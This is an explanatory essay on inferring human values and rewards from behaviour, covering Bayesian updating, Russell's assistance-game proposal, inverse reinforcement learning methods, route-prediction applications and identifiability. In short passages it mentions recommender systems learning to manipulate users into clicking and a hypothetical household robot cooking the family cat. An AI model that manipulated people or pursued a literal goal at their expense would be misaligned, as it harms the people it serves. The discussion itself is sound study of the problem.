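# Inferring human values from behaviour: what purchases, smiles, attention and argument reveal

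## Behaviour as evidence of value

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what people do to what they want or consider important. People constantly make such inferences about one another, usually without noticing. Economists make them from purchases, and psychologists from faces and gaze. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have had a formal method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), for computing a set of goals that would explain a record of someone's actions. Interest has grown because machines now make choices on people's behalf, and nobody has found a reliable way to write down in advance everything those people care about.

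A museum visitor who stands in front of a painting for a minute may be enjoying it, puzzled by a detail in it, or just waiting for her friends to come out of the gift shop. The three cases look the same from across the room, but a guide who came over to help should do something different in each.

### What she does, what she wants and what is good for her

A museum visitor skips lunch to stand in front of a painting. Standing there is her behaviour, and it becomes a signal when somebody uses it as evidence of what she values, whether or not she meant to communicate anything. Her preference is a ranking in which the painting comes above the museum café, at least for the next minute. A value, meaning something she considers important, may explain that preference. Perhaps her father taught her to look at things slowly, and she thinks life would be worse without that kind of attention. The same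 value would explain why she reads poems twice and never rents the audio guide. She could also give it as a reason for what she does, which she could not do with a ranking alone.

Her welfare is how well things go for her, and it can differ from all of this. She is faint with hunger, and soup would have done her more good. Finally, a reward function is a rule used by whoever is modelling her. It gives a number to each situation or action, say 3 to the painting and 2 to the café. The numbers need only reproduce what she does, and don't have to correspond to anything in her head.

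*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) defines values as the abstract motivations that drive opinions and actions. It adds that how a person ranks her values shifts with the setting. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic. So even a correct reading of a person's values in a museum may not hold in a hospital.

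Economists often assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because there was little data on how drivers behave under other rates, Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from a model of how people own and trade cars, then simulated different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would improve the welfare of most citizens. Such a model calculates welfare from the inferred preferences, so a driver who gets more of what she would choose is better off more or less by definition. That assumption is workable for cars, but less so for skipped lunches and even less so for cigarettes.

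### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made human behaviour the foundation of a proposal for building AI. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles, which he repeats in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

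Russell argues against what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, where everyone can say what winning is, but it works badly for chores. Rawat and Rust, citing Christiano and colleagues, note that reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial and error to collect reward) gives a designer no guidance on which reward function would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Much of the trouble is that people leave out what they take for granted, and no set of instructions covers all of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the cat, which the owner hadn't thought to forbid.

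Social media recommendation systems typically optimize for clicks. Russell argues that a system with this objective will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, when it was only meant to learn what they like.

Uncertainty does more work in the proposal than it first appears to. If a machine could never learn anything further about its objective, Russell points out, it might as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as certain. Averaging stops being valid once more evidence may arrive, because then it can pay to wait, or to watch, or to leave an option open. He expects human behaviour to supply that evidence continually, while the machine is at work. (The mathematical form of the idea, the assistance game, makes person and machine players with one shared payoff that only the person knows.)

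Russell's proposal concerns preferences. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage of the book where Russell separates the everyday sense of "values", the things people use to settle moral dilemmas, from a technical sense that is close to utility and covers anything "from pizza to paradise". He means the technical sense, and says "preferences" to avoid confusion. Machines would learn a separate model of each person, rather than one list for everybody, and predict which life that person would prefer. The third principle therefore does not commit him to finding out what people hold important in the everyday sense, but it is still ambitious, because machines would have to predict preferences between whole lives as well as between pizzas.

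*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that IRL and assistance games derive an "ought" from an "is" by treating facts about how people behave as norms for how a machine should behave. This objection seems partly mistaken. Russell uses behaviour as evidence, much as a doctor uses a temperature reading, and the "ought" comes from his first principle, an explicit moral commitment to giving people what they prefer, which no observation could establish. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. It is that a machine designed to be uncertain about which utility function a person has still assumes she has one. The museum visitor may have no settled ranking of painting and lunch until she has to choose.

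Russell has recently restated his view without changing its substance. In September 2026, according to *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, a collection of his remarks on podcasts, he described choices as "evidence about what we want the future to be like". In October, OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that did badly in alignment tests prompted an interview with him, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's summary, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean machines that know exactly what humans want. He called that goal unattainable, which restates his second principle more pessimistically. He again cited King Midas, who stated his wish with perfect clarity and saw his food and family turn to gold.

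### When an observation counts as evidence

The usual measure of how strongly a behaviour supports one explanation over another is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true. For example, a long look at a painting supports "she is enjoying the painting" over "she is killing time" only to the extent that people who enjoy paintings take long looks more often than people who are killing time. If both groups did so equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the look would not be evidence for either explanation over the other, even if people who enjoy paintings almost always took long looks.

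The numbers in this museum example are invented. Before the visitor stops, an observer gives a probability of 0.3 to enjoyment, 0.3 to puzzlement and 0.4 to idleness, and assumes there are no other possibilities. The chance of looking that long is 0.6 for a visitor who enjoys the painting, 0.6 for a puzzled one and 0.1 for an idle one. Using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance to get 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives revised probabilities of 0.45 for enjoyment, 0.45 for puzzlement and 0.10 for idleness.

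The look nearly rules out idleness, but it does not separate enjoyment from puzzlement. Its probability is 0.6 under both, so they remain tied. Watching for longer may not help either, because if delighted and puzzled people are equally likely to linger, a second minute multiplies the odds by 1 again. The observer needs a signal that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose the visitor comes back to the painting before she leaves, and suppose the chance of that is 0.5 if she enjoyed it, 0.1 if it puzzled her (most people solve the puzzle or drop it) and 0.05 if she was idle.

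| Explanation | At the start | Chance of a long look | After the look | Chance of a return | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Puzzlement | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Idleness | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The second update assumes that, under each explanation, a long look doesn't change the probability of a return. If so, enjoyment is now much more likely than the alternatives.

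The 0.82 still depends on the probabilities the observer started with. A guard who has spent years hearing visitors ask what this painting is about might begin with 0.1 for enjoyment, 0.5 for puzzlement and 0.4 for idleness. Using the same chances as the observer, the guard reaches 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10 after the look, then puts enjoyment and puzzlement at 0.48 each after the return. The return multiplies the odds of enjoyment against puzzlement by five for both of them, so they agree about the strength of the evidence but still disagree about the visitor.

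The calculation also omits any explanation that isn't on the list. A thief studying the alarm would also look for a long time and come back, but the three probabilities would add up to 1 without including her. Even with a probability of 0.82, enjoyment is not enough to show a value, because it is as consistent with a weakness for bright colours as with a father's lessons in looking slowly.

### Where the chances come from

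In formal work, the chances come from a model of how the person decides. Rawat and Rust describe the Markov decision process, the model that economists and IRL researchers share. A situation, or "state", is everything that bears on the choice at a given moment: which room the visitor is in, how tired her feet are, how long until closing. An action is something she can do there, such as stay, walk on or leave. Her action and chance together determine the next situation. A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which she picks an action in each situation. The 0.6 in the table is part of a policy, the probability that a visitor who enjoys this painting takes a particular action in front of it.

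The person in the model wants the largest total reward over time, but discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Impatience and taste can therefore produce the same act. Suppose that staying with a painting is worth 1 now, that walking on is worth nothing now and 1.2 in the next room, and that the visit then ends either way. She walks on if her discount factor is 0.9, because walking is then worth 1.08, but stays if it is 0.8, because walking is then worth only 0.96. An observer who sees her stay might conclude that she likes this painting better than the next one, even though she likes the next one better.

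Rawat and Rust also deal with a problem in this account. Someone who maximises reward in such a model will almost always have one best action in each situation, so her policy should not be random, and "six times in ten" would make no sense. The economists get around this by assuming that the observer sees only part of the situation. The visitor knows that her knee hurts, and the guard does not. The 0.6 then measures the guard's ignorance at least as much as anything about the visitor.

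Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on these questions as Russell's doctoral student, treats preference inference as ordinary behaviour modelling with one added assumption, that the person is trying to accomplish something (Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences*, 2018). This assumption helps predict behaviour in new situations. A table of what a visitor did in front of paintings in the old wing doesn't cover the new wing, but if we guess that she loves seascapes, we can predict what she will do there too, though the prediction will be wrong if the guess is.

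### Signals that people send and signals that leak

So far the visitor has ignored whoever is watching. She stands there for her own reasons, and much of what an observer learns is a by-product of behaviour like this. But she can also send signals deliberately. She can point, say that she loves this one, or linger because she knows that the guide chooses the next room by noticing where people stop.

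The likelihoods change if the visitor lingers on purpose. If she wants the guide to show her more of what she enjoys, she will spend longer on those paintings and hurry past the rest, including some that puzzle her. The chances of a long look might then be 0.9 if she enjoys the painting, 0.3 if it puzzles her and 0.05 if she is idle (these numbers are also invented). A minute in front of the same painting now raises the probability of enjoyment from 0.3 to 0.71, compared with 0.45 before. If she is instead with a date who she hopes will find her cultured, she lingers whatever she feels. The chance of a long look is then 0.6 in all three cases, so seeing one doesn't change any of the probabilities.

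*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an action reveals to an assisting machine depends on the person's entire policy, because the policy fixes the likelihoods. To interpret the action, one has to know what the person would have done had she wanted something else. Russell's chapter treats this dependence on policy as the main difference between assistance games and plain IRL, since a person who knows the machine is there may act to teach it. Hadfield-Menell reports that when he and his colleagues modelled the teaching explicitly, the machine could learn much faster. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which still works from Russell's three principles, models deliberate messages as a signalling game, in which only one player has private information. The person reports preferences, and the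 machine learns her utilities from the reports.

A deliberate signal is stronger evidence only if the observer knows it is deliberate. A guide who mistakes the teaching visitor for an ordinary one will stop at 0.45 and waste most of the visitor's effort. A guide who mistakes an ordinary visitor for a teaching one will go to 0.71 on a look that supports only 0.45, and may take someone who was merely puzzled by a painting to see six more by the same artist.

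## Inverse reinforcement learning: from actions to a reward function

In the museum example, the observer used invented probabilities to compare three explanations of a long look. Inverse reinforcement learning also compares explanations, but the explanations are reward functions and the probabilities come from a model of how people choose.

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. A survey post on the forum LessWrong gives some of his motives. The reward functions of humans and animals can't be observed directly, so they have to be inferred from what humans and animals do. Inferring an expert's reward function can also be a useful intermediate step for a machine learning a task from that expert. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman had posed a version of the problem earlier, in 1964,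 and by the late 1980s economists were estimating people's rewards with equations that computer scientists later derived for themselves.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a woman walking to work each morning chooses between a quiet street, which takes 12 minutes, and a noisy one, which takes 10. To infer her reward function, an observer needs a record of what she did and the rest of the Markov decision process (the situations, the actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and her discount factor). The inferred function, r(s, a), gives the reward for taking action a in situation s.

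In practice r is often a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action. Here one feature could be 1 for a quiet street and 0 for a noisy one, and another could be the walking time in minutes. The observer then only has to find two weights, and can apply them to streets the woman has never walked down.

The worth of an action, written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. This is easy to calculate at the walker's corner, because both streets end at her office. In a whole city, each turn leads to more turns, so for each candidate reward function the program has to work out how someone with that reward would plan an entire trip. Most of the computing in IRL goes into this planning.

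### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the person always takes the best action. They began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the situation, so the immediate reward is the same whatever she does and drops out of the comparison. All that matters is where each action leads. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the resulting condition for costs. For rewards the sign turns round:

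(P − Pₐ)(I − βP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a

Here r is the list of unknown rewards, one for each situation. P is a table of the probabilities of moving between situations if she follows her observed policy, and Pₐ is the same table if she takes action a instead. β is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The product (I − βP)⁻¹ r gives the total discounted reward she can expect from each situation if she sticks to her policy. The condition therefore requires that departing from the policy once never leads, on average, to a better situation. The unknown rewards are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, so this is a finite set of linear inequalities, which computers can solve easily.

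A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies these conditions, because someone who gets nothing out of anything has no reason to behave differently. Ng and Russell's answer was a maximum-margin rule, which *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes as choosing the reward function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. The rule needs a cap on the size of the rewards, because doubling them all would double the gap. It has some appeal, since a reward function that leaves a person nearly indifferent does little to explain why she always does the same thing. But it is only a convention, because nothing in her behaviour shows that her second choice was far behind her first.

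The rule also works badly when behaviour is inconsistent. Suppose the walker takes the quiet street on 73 of 100 days. If all 100 choices were optimal, the two streets must be worth exactly the same to her, so there is no gap to maximise and the 73 is a coincidence. Ratliff and colleagues refined the rule in 2006 to require a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from the observed behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the refined rule still works poorly when no single reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They expect this to happen often, because people are imperfect and models leave out things that people care about.

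### Matching feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aim for a machine that does about as well as the expert by the expert's own standards. This is an easier target because the machine doesn't have to recover her reward function.

Their argument assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The total reward for a walk is then the same weighted sum of the walk's feature counts, which are the totals of each feature along the way (with later amounts discounted, if the model discounts). Over her 100 days, the walker averages 0.73 quiet streets and 11.46 minutes a day. A robot with the same two averages gets the same average reward as she does whatever the weights are, so it can match her without anyone knowing how much she likes quiet.

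The argument depends heavily on the list of features. If she takes the quiet street because it has a bakery, and the list leaves bakeries out, a robot can match her quiet and minutes perfectly on another street without ever passing the bakery. Different behaviours can also produce the same averages, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. A robot that takes the quiet street for 73 days and then the noisy one for 27 has the right averages, and so does one that picks a street at random each morning with a 73% chance of quiet. Abbeel and Ng offer no rule for choosing between them.

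### Softmax choice

A more forgiving assumption is that people take the better option more often than the worse one, without always doing so. In softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of action a in situation s is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where π is the policy and the sum runs over every action b open to the person, including a itself. The exponential turns any worth, positive or negative, into a positive number, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise scale σ controls how much differences in worth matter. When σ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she more or less picks at random.

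With two options, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference in worth divided by the noise scale, σ. The walker's odds of taking the quiet street are 73 to 27, or about 2.70, and ln(73/27) is 0.99. So the quiet street is worth about 1σ more to her than the noisy one. With only a hundred days of data, a standard 95% interval for this difference is wide, running from about 0.55σ to 1.44σ.

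Units of noise are hard to interpret, but a change in her circumstances can convert them into minutes of walking. Suppose roadworks lengthen the quiet street from 12 minutes to 15, and she now takes it on only 50 days in 100. The difference in worth between the streets has dropped from 1 to 0, so three extra minutes reduce the quiet street's worth to her by 1 unit. She is now indifferent between the streets although the quiet one takes 5 minutes longer, so quiet must be worth 5 minutes of walking to her. That figure doesn't depend on σ, provided σ stayed the same during the roadworks.

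In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir put this choice model into Bayes' rule to get Bayesian IRL. The method multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the softmax probability of the person's actions under that candidate. In the walker's case, with just two candidates, the quiet street is worth 1 unit more under the first and the streets are equal under the second. Her 100 choices favour the first by about 59,000 to 1, a likelihood ratio like those in the museum. In realistic problems there are too many candidates to do the sum directly, so the program samples reward functions in proportion to their probability. The output is a spread of reward functions, which at least shows how unsure the observer should be.

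Rawat and Rust also report, from the same work, that the maximum-margin rule gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The rule therefore makes an assumption about people as well as breaking ties. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis think the weakest point of Bayesian IRL is the ad hoc way it combines rewards and policies. Their version puts a prior on σ, so the program estimates both what the person wants and how carefully she chooses.

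### Maximum entropy and the soft Bellman equation

Bayesian IRL treats a person's current choice as noisy but calculates the value of the future as if every later choice will be perfect. Ziebart and colleagues show the problem with a small example in which three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. One route splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a street until a second junction. In Bayesian IRL, both turns at the first junction are equally good, so each gets a probability of 50%. The lone route therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the probabilities are different, although the routes are the same.

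They start with all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed feature counts, and choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The aim is to make some paths more probable than others only as far as the counts require. The result is a softmax over whole paths, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, so each of the three routes has a probability of one third.

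To produce the same probabilities one turn at a time, the value of a future situation has to allow for noisy choices there too. This is the job of the soft Bellman equation, which comes in two parts:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

In the first line, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. The second line gives the value of situation s, with a sum over the actions available there. An ordinary Bellman equation would use the worth of the best action instead. The soft value is higher than that, and by more when there are several good actions.

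In an example with σ = 1 and no discounting, each of the three routes is worth w. The second junction has two actions worth w, so its value is w + ln 2. At the first junction, the turn towards the second junction is therefore worth w + ln 2, and the turn towards the lone route is worth w. Softmax choice gives odds of 2 to 1, so the turn towards the second junction has probability two thirds. This splits evenly between the two routes beyond it, so each of the three routes has probability one third, as it should.

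It is not clear that the maximum entropy model should give equally rewarding paths equal probability. If two of three such paths from A to B share a street and differ only in which side of a fountain they pass, most people would say there are two routes. The model counts three, so it predicts that two thirds of walkers will pass the fountain.

A different problem arises when actions have uncertain outcomes. The entropy of whole paths then includes randomness from the world. Rawat and Rust explain that maximising this entropy makes the modelled person look fond of risk. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced path entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices.

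### Finding the weights

It remains to find the weights, usually written θ. The usual method is to maximise the log-likelihood L(θ), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed behaviour. Its gradient, which shows how L changes as each weight goes up, turns out to be very simple:

∇L(θ) = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observed counts come from the record. The expected counts are what the model predicts for someone with weights θ. If the person took more quiet streets than the model predicts, the weight on quiet is too low and should rise.

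If "quiet" is the only feature in the walker example and σ is 1, a model with a starting weight of 0 predicts 0.50 quiet streets a day, compared with 0.73 in the record. Adding the difference to the weight raises it to 0.23, and the model then predicts 0.56. The next difference is 0.17, which raises the weight to 0.40. After enough rounds, the weight settles at 0.99, the same answer as before.

In a road network, each round takes more work. The program first works backwards from the destination, using the soft Bellman equation to compute the value of every situation and, from those values, the probability of every turn. It then works forwards from the starting point, using those probabilities to compute how often such a person would travel along each road, which gives the expected counts. It adjusts the weights and starts again. Ziebart and colleagues show that when each action has only one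 possible outcome, L has no false peaks where the program could get stuck. At the true peak the gradient is zero, so the observed and expected counts are equal. This is Abbeel and Ng's condition again, now with a rule for choosing among the policies that satisfy it.

### The economists' version

Economists had derived these equations in a different way. In 1987 John Rust published a model of when the maintenance superintendent of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced bus engines. The model extended Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices to sequences of choices, and gave rise to the field known as dynamic discrete choice.

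In Rust's model, actions look random because the observer can't see everything that influences them. Each action has a reward r(s, a) that the observer can model, plus a hidden amount, such as the value to the walker of posting a letter on the noisy street that morning. She takes the action with the highest total. Rawat and Rust show that if the hidden amounts follow a particular bell-like curve (the type 1 extreme value distribution) and are independent from one day to the next, the probability of each action is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected value of the best total is exactly the soft Bellman equation. They call causal-entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to these models. The computation is also similar, with an outer loop that adjusts the rewards and an inner loop that solves the person's planning problem. They concede that economists chose that curve and assumed independence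 largely because they make the calculations manageable. Independence doesn't suit a hidden factor such as a sprained ankle, which is likely to last into the next day.

The fields agree on the formula but disagree about what the randomness represents. Economists attribute it to reasons the observer can't see, while Bayesian IRL treats it as error. Rawat and Rust read maximum entropy methods as assuming that people like mixing their actions for its own sake, and they can't see why anyone would. That reading may be a little unfair. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues say behaviour looks uncertain partly because the observer lacks information and partly because of intrinsic randomness, and they argue for maximum entropy based on what an observer is entitled to assume.

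The 100 days of walking fit every reading equally well, but which reading is right matters to anyone who wants to help the walker. Suppose the city is considering closing the noisy street to pedestrians. Let the noisy street be worth 0 and the quiet one 1, with σ = 1. If the walker has hidden reasons for her choices, having both streets is worth ln(e + 1), or 1.31, because she can use whichever suits her that morning. Closing the noisy one would leave her with 1, a loss of 0.31. If her 27 noisy days were mistakes, she currently gets only 0.73 on average, and the closure would make her better off by 0.27. The same inferred reward function therefore supports keeping the street open under the first reading and closing it under the second.

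### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to predict which routes taxi drivers choose. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They split this into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403. The road map had over 300,000 segments. The model's features were 22 counts for each route, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left and right turns.

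Given the start and end of a test trip, the model's most likely route covered on average 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, and it matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. (Rawat and Rust report the first figure as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths, but it is an average share of distance.) Assuming that everyone takes the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43% on the same two measures. The maximum-margin method covered 75.3% of the distance on average, and the choice model from Bayesian IRL covered 77.3%. The improvement over the fastest route is modest, which is unsurprising because taxi drivers mostly want to get there quickly.

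The learned weights may be more interesting than the score. Ziebart and colleagues fixed motorway driving at 65 miles an hour, which let them express every other weight in seconds, just as the roadworks let us measure the walker's liking for quiet in minutes. Each extra road segment, for example, added the equivalent of 1.4 seconds to the driving time.

They also tried the method on a day's activities for 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Their model needed 118.3 bits to encode a day, where fewer is better, against 122.6 for a simple model that predicts each activity from the previous one. Their model also used the time of day and facts such as age and gender, so even this small gain may owe little to the inferred rewards. Daily activities are a harder case than driving, where the destination is known and the possible routes are on a map.

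### Google Maps

The largest published application is also about roads. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trained a reward function on 110 million trips, over a worldwide map with 200 million situations. The reward function has 360 million parameters. Most are adjustments to single road segments, and the rest weigh features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

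The baseline was travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The measure was how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the one the driver took. For driving worldwide, this match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, the relative improvement was about 24%, though only in nine test cities. The claim of 16 to 24% better route quality is based on these figures, so "quality" here means agreement with what drivers did.

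The choice of algorithm made little difference. In the nine test cities, with the largest reward function, Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy IRL and Barnes and colleagues' own method each matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of car trips. Their method applies softmax choice to the next few turns and assumes the best route after that. Applying softmax to no turns gives a maximum-margin method, applying it to one gives Bayesian IRL, and applying it to all of them gives maximum entropy IRL. Ten turns worked best and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, considering nearby alternatives and approximating the rest of the route, but a difference of a fraction of a percentage point is weak evidence for that.

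The size of the reward function mattered more. In the same cities, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of car trips, a small linear reward function trained with the team's method matched 45.5%, and the largest one matched 50.3%. Over half of the gain therefore came from extra parameters, many of them for single streets, and some of what those parameters capture isn't preference. In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program fitted their behaviour by giving the gated segment a large bonus. The bonus works very well as a correction to the map, but reading it as a preference would wrongly imply that drivers like going through the gate.

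The trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were presumably following directions from Google Maps. If so, the demonstrations show which routes the old system recommended as well as which ones people like. Barnes and colleagues warn that, even after much filtering, the reward function will include some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

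If the aim is to do what people do, a program could skip the reward function and learn the policy directly, by recording which action people take in each situation. This method, called imitation learning, requires no theory of what people want, and it may be enough for a task that never changes.

In a follow-up with the Pittsburgh data, Ziebart and colleagues compared their method with models that predict the next turn from the destination and the driver's previous turns. The best of these matched 62.5% of the distance, which was worse than assuming everyone takes the fastest route (72.5%). The reward-based model, now with information about traffic and time of day, matched 82.6%. There are too many combinations of place and destination to record a driver in all of them, but a preference for wide roads can still help predict routes to new destinations. Barnes and colleagues note that a table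 of rewards needs one number for each action in each situation, while a table of turns needs a separate copy for every destination, and their map has 200 million possible destinations.

A reward function can also allow a machine to do better than the person it learned from. In simulations, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred the rewards of agents that chose imperfectly, then computed new policies for those rewards. The new policies beat the agents' own, by the agents' own standards. A perfect imitator would have copied the mistakes. (This takes for granted that they were mistakes. The walker with a letter to post would not thank a robot for improving her route.)

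Finally, the world may change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that predicting how investors would respond to a new tax on trading requires knowing their preferences, not just how they trade now. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot known as an ant. An ant trained by imitation failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs, because it had copied movements that needed all four. An ant with two working legs learned to crawl when it was given a reward function that Fu and colleagues had inferred from the demonstrations.

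Fu and colleagues proved that their method recovers a reward function that still works when the environment changes, but their proof assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and that each action's outcome is certain. Outside those conditions, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them mix facts about the old environment with the preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city. If those rewards partly reflect how city traffic moves, the car may drive well there and fail on country roads.

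## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

A longer record of city driving would not have let the self-driving car determine which of the reward functions that fit the data was right. Identification is the problem of whether the data single out one explanation. The problem has known remedies when people choose well, but when they make mistakes, no amount of observation solves it without some assumption about those mistakes.

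### What good choices leave open

Suppose the woman walking to work reaches a corner where she can turn left through a park or right through a market. Both routes end at her office. She turns left on 73% of days, and the observer has watched long enough to know that figure exactly. If she follows a softmax choice rule with a noise scale of 1 and does not discount the future, then odds of 73 to 27 mean, as with the quiet street, that turning left is worth about 1 more to her in the long run than turning right.

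Her choice reveals only the difference in worth between the two turns, which could be worth 1 and 0, or 51 and 50. It also doesn't show when the reward arrives, because the worth of an action includes everything that comes after it. She may love the park, or she may not care about it and enjoy the turn itself because a friendly dog lives on that corner.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent numbers that behaviour supplies. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. Ten corners with three possible turns at each would give 30 unknowns and 20 independent numbers. Watching for longer makes those 20 numbers more precise but doesn't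 add any more.

They also prove what the missing part looks like. Pick any number v(s) for each situation. Then

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

is the one reward function that produces the observed policy and gives each situation the value v(s). Every choice of v gives another reward function that fits.

The simplest choice is to set every v to zero, which leaves r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s). The observer just takes logarithms of the observed frequencies, which gives −0.31 for turning left, −1.31 for turning right, and 0 for walking on through the park or the market, where there is nothing to decide. Rewards built this way fit any behaviour perfectly. Their exponentials are the observed frequencies, which add up to 1, so the soft value of every situation is ln 1, or 0. The future then contributes nothing, and the softmax formula reproduces the observed frequencies.

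Setting v to 1 in the park, 0 in the market and 1.31 at the corner gives a more natural answer. Both turns are now worth nothing in themselves, and the walk through the park is worth 1. The predicted frequencies are the same as before.

A walker who always took her best action would reveal even less, because a reward of 1 for whatever she did and 0 for everything else would fit her behaviour perfectly.

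### Shaping, and what happens when the park closes

Reward shaping turns one of these functions into another. It adds a bonus h(s) when a person arrives in a situation and subtracts the same amount when she leaves (with an adjustment for discounting). Giving the park a bonus of 1 adds 1 to the reward for the left turn and subtracts 1 from the reward for walking through the park. Her total reward for the trip doesn't change, so neither does her behaviour, but under the new function she loves turning left rather than the park.

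Suppose the council closes the park and sends the left-hand path through the market. If she loved the park, the two turns are now equally good and she will turn left on 50% of days, but if she loved turning left, she will still do so on 73%. Both reward functions fitted every day of the old record, so the council can't use it to choose between them.

The logarithmic reward also does badly here. Its soft value is zero in every situation, wherever the actions lead, so it predicts that she will keep choosing exactly as she did, whatever the council changes. This makes it equivalent to imitation learning. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised many economic models for the same weakness.

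Some predictions are still safe because they are the same under every reward function that fits the record. Suppose a trader in the market starts paying the walker 1 unit to turn right. That removes the difference between the turns, whether she loved the park or the turn itself, so every reward function that fits predicts a 50% chance of each turn. Rawat and Rust point to recent work on which predictions are safe in this way. The observer can predict the walker's response to a known change in the payment for an action, but has trouble predicting her response when the action leads somewhere new.

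### Pinning the reward down

One remedy is to assume a known reward for one action in each situation, called the anchor action. These rewards supply the n missing numbers. For example, a reader of a serialised novel can stop after any episode, and it may be reasonable to assume that stopping has a reward of 0.

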